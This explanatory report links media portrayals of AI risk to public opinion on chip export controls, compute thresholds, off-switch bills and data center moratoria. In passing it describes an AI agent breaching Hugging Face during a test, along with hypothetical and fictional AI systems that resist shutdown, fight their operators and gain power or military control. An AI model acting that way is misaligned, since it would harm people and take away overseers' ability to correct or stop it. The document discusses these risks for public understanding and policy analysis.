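# Media framing of AI risk and public views of AI hardware policy

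## AI hardware, the rules proposed for it, and how media effects are measured

AI hardware policy is the set of rules on the physical equipment used for artificial intelligence (AI). It covers who may buy advanced chips, how exporters track them, how much computation a developer may use on one system before legal duties begin, and where companies may build data centers, which house the networked computers that train and run AI. In the United States, officials from county boards to Congress were arguing over such rules in late 2026, and pollsters had begun asking the public about them.

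Few people have any direct experience of AI hardware, but films about machines that turn on their makers have been shown for decades, and news reports of AI going wrong are now common. Films and news may therefore shape how dangerous people think AI is, and those beliefs may in turn shape what people want done about the hardware. Most studies test only one of these two links. Researchers who study films and news rarely ask about chips, and few pollsters who ask about chips also ask what respondents watch or read.

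### Chip, model and robot

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that AI needs. It is a physical object that is made in a factory, shipped across borders and powered by electricity. A model is the trained software that produces an AI system's output, in practice a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file and suitable chips can run it, and copying it costs almost nothing. A robot is a machine with sensors and motors, unlike a chatbot, which has no body. Some robots use AI models to choose their movements, but many follow ordinary programmed instructions.

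*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies certify the developers of the most advanced models. The proposal covers software, which Ball calls "infinitely scalable and replicable". It excludes robots, drones and self-driving cars because Ball tentatively believes existing law handles them reasonably well.

An export ban on chips can stop a shipment, leaving the would-be buyer with less equipment for training the next model or running many copies of a current one. The ban does not recall a model that someone in the buyer's country has already copied, and it does not by itself prevent a customer there from renting a chip in another country over the internet. Rules on models, such as a duty to test before release, bind the developer, but they become much less effective once the weights are public because, as Ball notes,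 people who hold the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often with very little computing. Safety law for robots covers machines in factories or on streets. It would not have applied to the July 2026 incident in which an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, because that attack involved only software.

Conflation here means treating chips, models and robots as one thing when judging a risk or a rule. Someone who pictures a killer robot on hearing "AI chip" may still favor a chip rule, possibly for sound reasons, but is likely to be wrong about what the rule would do.

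### Export controls and chip tracking

An export control is a government limit on selling listed goods to certain countries or buyers. The American limits for AI chips are numerical. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a Commerce Department rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, sets them at a "total processing performance" of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The performance score is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, which is below the performance limit.

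Officials review applications to ship such chips from the United States to China case by case, and presume they will deny applications for faster ones. Because chips are physical products, regulators can attach extensive conditions to their export. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users connected with China, Russia and six other places.

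Congress may tighten the rules on AI chip exports. A senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill on December 8, 2026, and the House could vote on it the same week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The bill, which was not yet law, would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, make businesses track their chips, and press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told the reporters that it would also ban exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make remote access to AI chips subject to licensing, which would narrow the rental gap. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee had endorsed the chip measures five days before the text was released, according to Political Wire's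 *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The tracking proposal, the Chip Security Act, is meant to catch smuggling. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections of the buyer's site, attestations by companies, and location pings. In a typical ping scheme, the chip answers a signal from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. The chip industry's trade association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it.

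A weaker version could satisfy the same law. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the text a House committee passed in March requires only one method, lets the Commerce Department choose which, and says inspections need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when the inspector is due can move the chips. Rehman disclaims any legal training, but the objection is common in arms control and requires little such training.

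### Compute thresholds and the number 10^26

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a legal duty applies, such as reporting or publishing safety plans. Congress has not enacted a compute threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets one at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since rescinded.

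The number is less abstract than it looks. Suppose a developer has 25,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. (A chip of the H200 class can do about 10^15 at its peak; in real training much of that goes to waste while chips wait for data.) Then:

- all the chips together do 25,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 10^19 operations a second;
- reaching 10^26 operations takes 10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds;
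- at 86,400 seconds to the day, that is about 116 days.

A regulator can check each figure used to calculate a training run's compute against chip invoices, data center electricity bills, and the run's start and end dates. The developer can also calculate the total before training starts, when there is no model to examine. Judging what a finished model can do is much harder. Evaluators have to invent tests, draw out the model's best performance, and decide which score counts as dangerous. A model that fails a test today may also pass it next month with better tools or more time to work.

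The count measures the effort that goes into a model, though, rather than its ability. Ball argues that thresholds written before "reasoning" models (models given heavy further training after the first round) missed them even though they were plainly among the most advanced systems. He also puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year, so a fixed number of operations produces a more capable model each year, and a threshold that once covered a few giant companies will eventually cover small firms. He favors regulating companies instead of models.

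Some evidence also casts doubt on how much compute matters. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and found that more of them named talent than compute as a limit on their choice of projects. It concluded that compute is not an "all-purpose lever". But the respondents who used the most compute worried most about running short, and a threshold of 10^26 operations applies only to the heaviest users.

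### Shutdown powers

An off switch is any guaranteed means of shutting down an AI system. A company can close its customers' accounts and stop serving a model, or a data center's operator can cut the power, but neither step affects copies of the model on other people's machines. Some researchers have proposed building the switch into the hardware, using chips that stop working unless their digital license is periodically renewed. This might also stop copies on other people's machines, if those machines contain the new chips.

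The leading American proposal, the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), leaves this open. It would amend homeland security law to require certain firms to keep "a technical capability with respect to shutting down certain technology". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and firms that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. In late November the bill was still in committee, and no federal law required an off switch in AI chips. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers have left unclear who would pull the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

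The bill also sets a kind of compute threshold, measured in dollars. It covers systems whose training cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, provided that an operator offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The 116-day run above uses about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $139 million and exceed the $100 million threshold. At $1.40, the same run would cost $97 million and fall below it.

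Lieu and his cosponsor introduced the act days after the Hugging Face breach, just after OpenAI disclosed it, but the act might not have applied to that breach. A covered incident must happen outside structured testing and involve a system offered to third parties. The breach began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

### Data center siting and moratoria

Data center rules determine where companies may build, how large the centers may be, and the terms for power and water. According to Hunter (2026), in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*, data centers typically need no federal permit, so states and localities hold most of the power, and a federal law of December 3, 2026 that speeds up infrastructure permits leaves that largely unchanged. By early November, a research group affiliated with the University of Virginia had reviewed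 more than 300 local moratoriums (temporary stops on new projects) in force across 45 states. The number of new moratoriums had fallen from 73 in June to 28 in September.

New York went further on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide data center moratorium, which halts new facilities that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). It lasts one year, according to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026). *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that a stricter bill was on its way to the governor in early December.

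The stated reasons for the moratoriums mostly concern land, water and the electric grid, and the size limits are based on those concerns. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the 25,000 chips in the worked example need about 38 megawatts. A company could build that data center in New York under the moratorium and train a model there past 10^26 operations within four months. The moratorium does not affect data centers already running or the models they hold. People who vote for a moratorium because they fear AI are therefore supporting a measure that local governments designed for other purposes, and those who vote for it because of their electricity bills may have no view on AI risk.

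### Framing, priming and cultivation

Researchers have three main ideas about how a story could change what people think, and the ideas work on different timescales.

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some aspects over others. For example, an accurate report on chip exports can focus on China's military or on an American company's lost sales. To test a frame, researchers write two versions of a story, randomly assign readers to one of them and compare the readers' answers. Survey questions also contain frames. In a June 2026 poll reported in *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), the AI Policy Institute described the Chip Security Act as a bill that would make exporters "add security checks". The phrase "tracking devices" might have led to a different answer about the same bill.

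Priming makes an idea easier to recall just before a question, which may influence the answer. For example, someone asked about off switches after watching a clip of a murderous robot has the robot in mind. This can happen even if the clip didn't persuade them of anything, and the effect may be gone by the next day. A follow-up survey a few weeks later helps distinguish a temporary effect from a changed belief, but many studies omit it because it costs money.

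Cultivation theory holds that long exposure to recurring stories gradually shapes beliefs about the world. The communication scholar George Gerbner developed it in the 1970s while studying television violence and viewers' sense of danger. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to watch science fiction for twenty years, so the evidence comes from surveys that compare heavy viewers with light ones. Heavy viewers may differ in other ways, such as how much they like technology, and those differences alone could explain a gap in beliefs. A correlation in a survey therefore does not establish cultivation. A ten-minute experiment that finds no effect does not refute it either, because the theory is about long exposure.

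### From portrayal to policy view

The assumption is that a portrayal of AI changes someone's belief about AI risk, and that this belief then changes their view of some hardware rule. Each research design provides evidence about a different part of this sequence.

| Design | What researchers record | Link they can test |
|---|---|---|
| Content analysis | How films, news and pictures show AI | Neither; it describes the portrayal |
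| Surveys of understanding | What people think AI is | Neither; it can reveal conflation |
| Surveys of viewers | Media habits and beliefs | Portrayal to belief, as a correlation |
| Experiments | Answers after a randomly assigned story | Portrayal to belief, as a cause; portrayal to policy view if the questions include one |
| Policy polls | Support for a rule | Belief to policy view, as a correlation, if the poll asks about both |
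| Cases | What officials saw, read and did | Neither; it traces influence on policymakers |

Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and they place it after a summer of "rogue" AI incidents. This timing is consistent with the first link, but it doesn't show that concern rose, because the same people may have been just as worried in the spring.

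The second link has a different difficulty, because people can support a hardware rule for other reasons. Daniel Colson, who directs the AI Policy Institute, took its June poll as evidence that voters see advanced chips primarily as a national security concern. He inferred that belief from answers about policy, and the published results include no question on whether AI might escape control. If Colson is right, however, a good part of the support for chip controls comes from rivalry with China and would exist even without films about rogue machines.

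Even if a film raises worry about AI and worry raises support for a chip rule, the film's effect on support may be hard to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that the film raises worry by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), and that each further standard deviation of worry raises support by 0.3 standard deviations. The film then raises support by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment with two equal groups would need about 8,700 participants in total to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

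## What films, news reports and pictures show about AI

In a content analysis, researchers collect films, articles or pictures and count how often chosen features appear. The counts cannot show what audiences believe or which policies they support, but they help test the common, only partly correct assumption that films and newspapers present AI mainly as a menace.

### Bodies, minds and motives in fiction

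Researchers who count AI characters in films find that many have physical bodies, but that fewer are villains than is popularly believed. DW's *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies* (2025) states the popular view in its title.

Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021), in *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, tagged 108 robots in 134 popular films. They defined a robot broadly, as an artificial entity that senses and acts using technology, so their list includes Samantha, the talking operating system in *Her*. Even so, 74 of the 108 (69%) have a humanoid body, and 63 of those 74 are made of metal or show metal under the skin. Of the 59 robot servants and assistants, 49 stay loyal to their owners. That figure excludes soldiers, which presumably do much of the killing, so it overstates how friendly film robots are in general. Oliveira and Yadollahi analyzed 34 popular films and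 franchises and found that robots tend to be either extremely sociable or violent, with the sociable kind slightly more common.

Fictional AI also tends to have a mind of its own. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, asked science fiction critics and writers to help choose 115 AI characters. Two experts then scored each character from 0 to 1 on features such as consciousness and friendliness, and agreed closely. A statistical procedure sorted the characters into four groups by similarity, with these average scores:

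| Group | Characters | Physical body | Human shape | Consciousness | Friendliness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 | Astro Boy |
| Buddy | 26 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.56 | HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.82 | Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films |
| Machine | 18 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.58 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

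The human, buddy and infrastructure groups contain 97 of the 115 characters, and all three average above 0.8 for consciousness. Friendliness averages about 0.73 across the whole list. Skynet is unusual in its group, where most characters mean well and the most common job is managing a facility. However, 93 of the characters come from novels and only seven from films, nearly half the works are Japanese, and the experts chose characters partly for variety. The shares therefore describe what writers have imagined better than what an American moviegoer has seen.

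It is hard to count how often films portray AI as hostile. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) searched the film database IMDb for robots and AI, collected the plot synopses of 113 films, and used software to group words by how often they occur together. The largest of the six groups, labelled "antagonist", held 27% of the text that the software could classify. The next largest, "support", held 22% and came mostly from the *Star Wars* films, where robots fight on the human side. These percentages are shares of text, not of films. The antagonist group's typical words include "grab", "door", "gun" and "truck", which would appear in the synopsis of any long chase, and much of its text comes from the *Terminator* series.

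All these results depend on which films the researchers included. An IMDb search for "artificial intelligence" returned 735 titles in 2020, according to SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024), an article on a book by Nadine Hammele. Hammele then excluded cyborgs and robots from other planets, which other researchers include. A study that starts from films with robots will also find many AIs with physical bodies.

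The counts also don't reflect fame. Saffari and colleagues give the loyal butler of a forgotten film the same weight as the T-800, the machine Arnold Schwarzenegger plays in *The Terminator*. Audiences clearly don't weigh them equally. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) asked 60 Hungarian students to imagine a bad future with AI, and many first pictured something from *Terminator*. DW's title may describe the films people remember.

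### The computers behind the characters

Saffari, Osawa and Peiro and their colleagues did not count how often a story shows the computers its AI runs on. The nearest measure for films is the smallest word group Peiro and colleagues found, which made up 8% of the classified text. Its typical words include "computer", "system", "government", "Soviet" and "military". It comes from films such as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) and *WarGames* (1983), in which a government hands part of its defense to a supercomputer.

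More often, films leave the machine room off screen. Skynet is a computer network, but *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018) notes that the Terminator films rarely depict it and that androids carry out its work. Researchers disagree about how to classify it. Osawa and colleagues class Skynet as infrastructure, while Saffari and colleagues list it as a robot with the model number T-5000.

Films that show AI hardware differ on what controlling it would achieve. In *2001* (1968), an astronaut shuts HAL down by pulling out its memory modules. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the heroes destroy a chip so that engineers can't use it to build Skynet. In *Terminator 3* (2003), they look for Skynet's central computer and learn that it has none, because the program has already spread through ordinary computers around the world. These scenes could leave a viewer in favor of off switches, in favor of chip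 controls, or convinced that neither would help.

### Progress and danger in the news

Before ChatGPT, American newspaper coverage of AI was mostly positive. Sentiment analyses of *The New York Times* found more optimism than pessimism about AI in every period, according to the literature review in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a survey of public opinion in eight countries.

Obozintsev studied frames as well as tone. She searched a news archive for items from 2007 to 2017 with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening, and drew a random tenth of the results, which gave her 58 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *USA Today*, and six segments from CNN. She coded each item for eight frames that researchers commonly find in science news, and an item could contain several.

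- Social progress, the frame in which AI improves lives, appeared in 43 of the 64 stories, or 67%. (The thesis prints 57%, which is an arithmetic slip.)
- "Pandora's box", in which the technology runs out of control, appeared in 21 (33%).
- Conflict and strategy, meaning who is ahead in the race to build AI, appeared in 20 (31%).
- Public accountability and governance, the frame closest to the subject of AI policy, appeared in five (8%).

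Because the sample has only 64 stories, the larger percentages could be off by about 12 points either way, but progress would still be well ahead of danger. The Pandora's box figure is less reliable because, when a second coder checked a fifth of the sample, the two coders agreed on that frame only slightly more often than chance would predict. Another pair of coders might have found noticeably more or less danger.

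A 2016 analysis by Fast and Horvitz, cited by Obozintsev, found that fears of losing control of AI had more than tripled in the news since the 1980s, though optimistic coverage still outweighed pessimistic coverage.

One explanation for the cheerful tone is that companies supply much of the news. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen titled their 2018 Reuters Institute report on the British media *An Industry-Led Debate*. In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) review this and later research and conclude that many stories repeat technology companies' claims without questioning them, and that business angles crowd out others. But a company that describes its product as immensely powerful gives reporters material for frightening stories as well as excited ones, and both exaggerate what the software can do.

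### What changed after ChatGPT

Sanguinetti and Palomo's study is the main evidence here that fear has risen. They collected 1,682 headlines about AI from ten newspapers in Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States, covering the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The number of headlines rose from 273 before the release to 1,409 after it. Positive sentiment fell by 26% and negative sentiment rose by 59%, yet positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones. This fits with Obozintsev's result, since the balance moved toward fear from a strongly favorable starting point.

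Sanguinetti and Palomo also built an "AI anxiety" index, which rose by 10.6%. They designed it to catch portrayals of AI as something alien and independent of people, and it is better read that way than as a measure of fear. The index combines nine features of a headline. Mentioning a danger such as an uprising raises the score, but so does making AI the subject of the sentence, using the future tense, using personal pronouns, or naming few people and places. A headline such as "How AI will change your garden" would score on several of these without alarming anyone. The nine features are also fairly loosely related, with a consistency score of 0.59, while researchers usually want at least 0.7.

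The average hides a split. The index fell by 7% in the five national papers and rose by 61% in the five regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newsrooms with little experience of the subject rushed to cover it, and the timing fits, since the *Manchester Evening News* published 27 times as many AI headlines after the launch as before. But part of the regional jump probably comes from a change in the mix of papers. The calmest of the ten, *La Voz de Galicia* in Spain, roughly doubled its AI headlines while the regional group as a whole published nearly five times as many, so its share of the group fell by more than half. The index rose by between 16% and 59% at the four regional papers for which the article discusses a change, which is less than the 61% for the group. (The fifth, *Ouest France*, published few AI headlines.)

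Views of AI may be more pessimistic on social media than in the news. Sanguinetti and Palomo cite a 2023 index of AI in Latin America in which 42% of coverage in digital news outlets was rated optimistic and 13% pessimistic. Of opinions on social media, 23% were rated optimistic and 31% pessimistic.

### Which harms the news reports

The tone of news coverage shows little about which dangers readers hear of. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied those dangers in a much larger collection of English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024. They searched a global news database for 41 AI terms, kept national outlets with a known political leaning, and were able to download 42,853 articles. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to select the articles that described negative effects of AI and to summarize each effect. This left 16,312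 articles from 27 countries. They then used the model to sort the effects into categories that two of the researchers had developed by hand on a sample of 1,060. An article could count in more than one category.

| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination |
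| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, harassment |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Electricity and water use, chipmaking |

The rogue machines seen in films are thus a minor theme in the news. Only 38% of the downloaded AI articles reported any harm, so existential risk appeared in roughly 3% of the whole collection. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of their articles against 6.8%).

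GPT-4o put about 15% of the hand-coded sample into a plainly wrong category, and Allaham and colleagues dropped six other categories because the model missed too many examples of them. Paywalls and dead links also kept them from collecting about three-quarters of the articles they wanted. These problems are unlikely to have moved existential risk from first place to fifth. The date matters more, because the collection ends in October 2024, well before the "rogue" AI incidents of summer 2026. A count of this year's coverage could look quite different.

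### Chips and data centers in the press

Only the environmental row of the table deals directly with hardware. It covers the electricity and water that AI systems consume, the manufacture of chips, and the mining of metals for them. These harms appeared in 1.9% of articles, or about 300 in almost three years. Left-leaning outlets raised them in 2.4% of their articles and right-leaning outlets in 0.7%.

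The count by Allaham and colleagues doesn't measure how much the press writes about chips or data centers, because they began with articles about AI and kept those that reported harm. It could easily miss a story about Nvidia's lost sales in China, or one about a zoning dispute that never mentions what the computers are for. The collection also predates New York's data center moratorium by 21 months. To find out how the press frames hardware, researchers would have to start from articles about chips and data centers and code each one for national security, trade, electricity, water and the danger of AI itself.

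The race frame, which appeared in nearly a third of Obozintsev's stories, would suit stories about chip exports to China. *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* (2026) examines how Spanish newspapers presented the European Union's main AI law from 2020 to 2024. Its themes are the risks of AI, "digital sovereignty" (Europe's control over its own technology) and the tension between protecting rights and encouraging innovation. Recent American reports divide by subject in a similar way. Shepardson and Freifeld's article on the defense bill has "China chip restrictions" in its headline, while reporting on moratoriums deals largely with power, water and land. If that pattern is general, people who follow hardware policy in the news would see arguments about China and electricity bills far more often than arguments about machines escaping control.

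### Robots as illustrations for software

Text and pictures may give different impressions of the same story. Only nine of Obozintsev's 64 stories referred to a fictional AI, and the *Terminator* references were typically in articles about autonomous weapons, where the comparison is somewhat apt. But people who work on AI risk remember *Terminator* pictures as common. Emilia Javorsky is a director at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI and nuclear weapons. She told Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute began talking about AI risk, "every article that came out about our work had a ..." Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risk, made the same complaint in 2018.

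These recollections come from people who were annoyed by the pictures, and "every article" is surely an exaggeration. Sanguinetti and Palomo, who studied only headlines, call images a blind spot in this research. But the complaint is plausible, because a language model is a file of numbers, which gives an editor nothing obvious to illustrate a story with. A photograph of a server rack would be accurate but dull, whereas readers recognize a metal skull with red eyes. Vicsek and Pinter say that stock photos and memes spread such images even to people who have never seen the films.

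A news outlet that prints a picture of a robot above an article about software plainly conflates the two. This may not matter to people who read the article, but many see only the headline and the picture.

### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

Many people who explain AI risk to the public reject the comparison outright, usually because it gives machines malicious motives. On a podcast in March 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper called it ridiculous to imagine that robots would "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and come with guns. The writer Sam Harris, interviewing Yudkowsky in 2018, dismissed the idea of spontaneously malicious machines as a cartoon. Javorsky likewise says that real AI systems are not malevolent.

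The argument they want people to hear instead rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to take some of the same steps. Suppose a company tells an AI system to keep its warehouses full. The system can't do this if someone switches it off, so staying on serves the goal, and so does acquiring more money and computing power. If the system is capable enough, the people who could switch it off become an obstacle, even if it doesn't hate them.

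In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer skluug replies that this is the plot of the films. In the first, a character explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the second, Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators "try to pull the plug", and it fights back. Similarly, HAL turns on its crew because they plan to disconnect it, which it believes would endanger the mission. Skluug suggests the critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a computer program does deliver a speech comparing humanity to a plague.

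Skluug is right about motive, and the critics have misremembered the film, but the rest of the comparison holds up less well. Skluug reduces the case for AI risk to two claims, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. *The Terminator* assumes both claims without explaining them. It never shows how engineers could train a system carefully and still end up with goals they didn't intend, which is what a skeptical listener most needs to hear. The films also make self-awareness the turning point, but the warehouse example works just as well if the system has no inner life.

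Skluug concedes several other differences between the film and the real argument. The real argument doesn't involve time travel. The film's war is fairly even, whereas a machine far cleverer than people would presumably leave them no chance, so the real risk might be "worse than Terminator". Some researchers also expect a less sudden disaster. Dylan Matthews made that case in Vox under the headline "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier", drawing on scenarios by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems gradually gain influence. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuasion, but Christiano later clarified that he meant power more generally, with control of the military as a central example, which makes one of his scenarios more like the film.

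The two sides also disagree about tactics, and in particular about how audiences react to the comparison with *Terminator*. Skluug suspects that the critics are really worried that people find the film silly, and thinks that denying the resemblance backfires. Listeners who are told that AI risk is nothing like the film, and then that machines might kill everyone, will wonder what they have missed. Skluug also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how two asteroid films in the 1990s coincided with growing political support for tracking asteroids. Piper thinks that the association with *Terminator* has already damaged the cause.

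For hardware policy, the robot is the most misleading part of the comparison with Skynet. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet does most of its killing with nuclear missiles that the military had placed under its control, and the androids come later, but posters and news illustrations show the android. Someone who thinks the android is the danger would sensibly ask for limits on armed robots, but those limits do nothing about attackers without bodies, like the one in the Hugging Face breach. Chip controls and compute thresholds apply to the computer system behind the androids, which is the part of Skynet that the films leave off screen.

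The scene with the plug is much closer to the current debate. Skynet's operators have a way to shut it down, but by the time they try, the system can stop them. A law requiring companies to have an off switch would have helped only if it also required the switch to work on a system that resists shutdown.

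## What people think AI is: chatbots, robots, software and chips

Many people who see a picture of a robot above an article on software know the difference, but some do not. Surveys of what people think AI is can show roughly how many are confused. These surveys don't test either of the links between portrayals and policy views, but they help interpret polls on chip rules, since some of the support may come from this confusion.

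### From robots to chatbots

Some of the most direct evidence of confusion comes from a British survey conducted a few years before ChatGPT. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 people from an online panel and weighted the answers to match the national population. They asked the 85% who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 people wrote an answer. Of these answers, 42% described computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions, which the researchers accepted as a plausible definition. Another 25% (156 answers) mentioned robots, including the answer "scary robots" that gave the article its title.

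The article's abstract says that this quarter "thought it meant robots", which overstates what the count shows. Someone who writes that AI is the software in phones and robots has mentioned robots without making a mistake. But about 290 people who had heard of AI gave no description, and they probably understood it less well than those who did. The true share of British adults who equated AI with robots could therefore be higher or lower than a quarter.

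In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American adults which of ten kinds of technology came to mind first when they thought of AI. Robotic automation systems drew 20%, text-generation tools 13% and customer support chatbots 10%. Robots appear to lead partly because the list splits chatbots into two options, which together drew 23%. People aged 45 and over were most likely to choose robotics, while younger adults were more likely to think first of text tools.

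Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports a February survey in which 5,119 adults said in their own words what first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including some who named *The Terminator* or *2001*, while 7% mentioned images and videos and 6% mentioned generative AI and language models. No other category reached 5%.

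| Survey | What the researchers asked | Robots | Chatbots and text tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave and colleagues, UK, published 2019 | How would you describe AI to a friend? | 25% mentioned them | Not reported |
| YouGov, US, August 2023 | Which of these ten comes to mind first? | 20% | 23% |
| Pew Research Center, US, February 2026 | What type of AI comes to mind first? | 8%, with science fiction | 29% |

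The three questions differ too much for the robot column to show that the public is slowly learning what AI is. Someone describing AI to a friend can use several sentences and mention robots along the way, while a first association has room for only one thing. A first association also reveals little about understanding. A mechanic who thinks of a Ferrari on hearing "car" does not believe that all cars are Ferraris, and someone who answers "ChatGPT" may not know what ChatGPT is.

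Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked respondents for "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". Chatbots and, loosely, robots are types of AI, but chips are not, so even a hardware engineer would have had little reason to answer "chip". The absence of chips from the common answers is therefore to be expected whether or not people understand hardware.

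### The same question, month after month

Asking the same question repeatedly is a better way to measure change. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues recruited about 1,000 people in the United States in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked participants to complete the sentence "AI is like" with a metaphor for how AI works. Software grouped the 11,790 usable answers by meaning, and the researchers then merged the groups by hand into 20.

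The most common comparisons were to a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Robots accounted for 8% and computers or software for 7%. None of the 20 groups is about chips or data centers.

As chatbots were becoming familiar, Americans grew more likely to compare AI to a robot and less likely to compare it to a computer. The correlation between the month and the share of answers was 0.72 for robots, where 1 would be a perfectly steady rise, and −0.92 for computers, an almost steady fall. The trend counts against the idea that ChatGPT made people stop associating AI with robots, though the series ends 18 months before Pew's survey.

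A metaphor isn't a definition, and people who say AI is like a robot may know that it isn't one. Some of the answers do imply a body, such as one that refers to the Terminator. Others, such as "a robot that tries to think", could also describe a chatbot.

The rise in comparisons to robots was part of a broader shift towards describing AI as a person. Comparisons to a teacher, a friend and an assistant also increased. To measure this shift, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to judge whether "he" or "she" would fit each sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like under this test, while "AI is a library" presumably does not. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. If this has continued, the more common mistake now may be to treat software as a person, whether or not people picture it as a robot.

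Other recent studies, which report less detail, find that few people define AI as a robot. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected definitions from the American public, who often used the nouns "computer", "machine", "technology" and "program". People with long experience of the field used words like "training" and "model". For *Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025), researchers at the University of Maryland and Texas Tech University ran two national surveys, one about AI at work and one about AI in daily life. Workers described efficiency and automation, while the general public named a range of everyday technologies. The researchers call these ideas "nuanced yet limited", which seems to fit most answers in this field.

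### Do people tell AI from robotics?

Open questions show what people mention, and it takes an experiment to show what they can tell apart. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *General attitudes toward AI*, ran one with 2,000 Americans. Each person saw the same ten products and ticked those that used a certain technology. The researchers randomly assigned the technology: a quarter of the sample considered AI, and the others automation, machine learning (software that learns from data) or robotics. Nobody received a definition. The questionnaire, *Appendix B*, gives the share of each group that ticked each product:

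| Product | AI | Automation | Machine learning | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants, such as Siri | 63% | 67% | 59% | 45% |
| Smart speakers | 55% | 61% | 47% | 36% |
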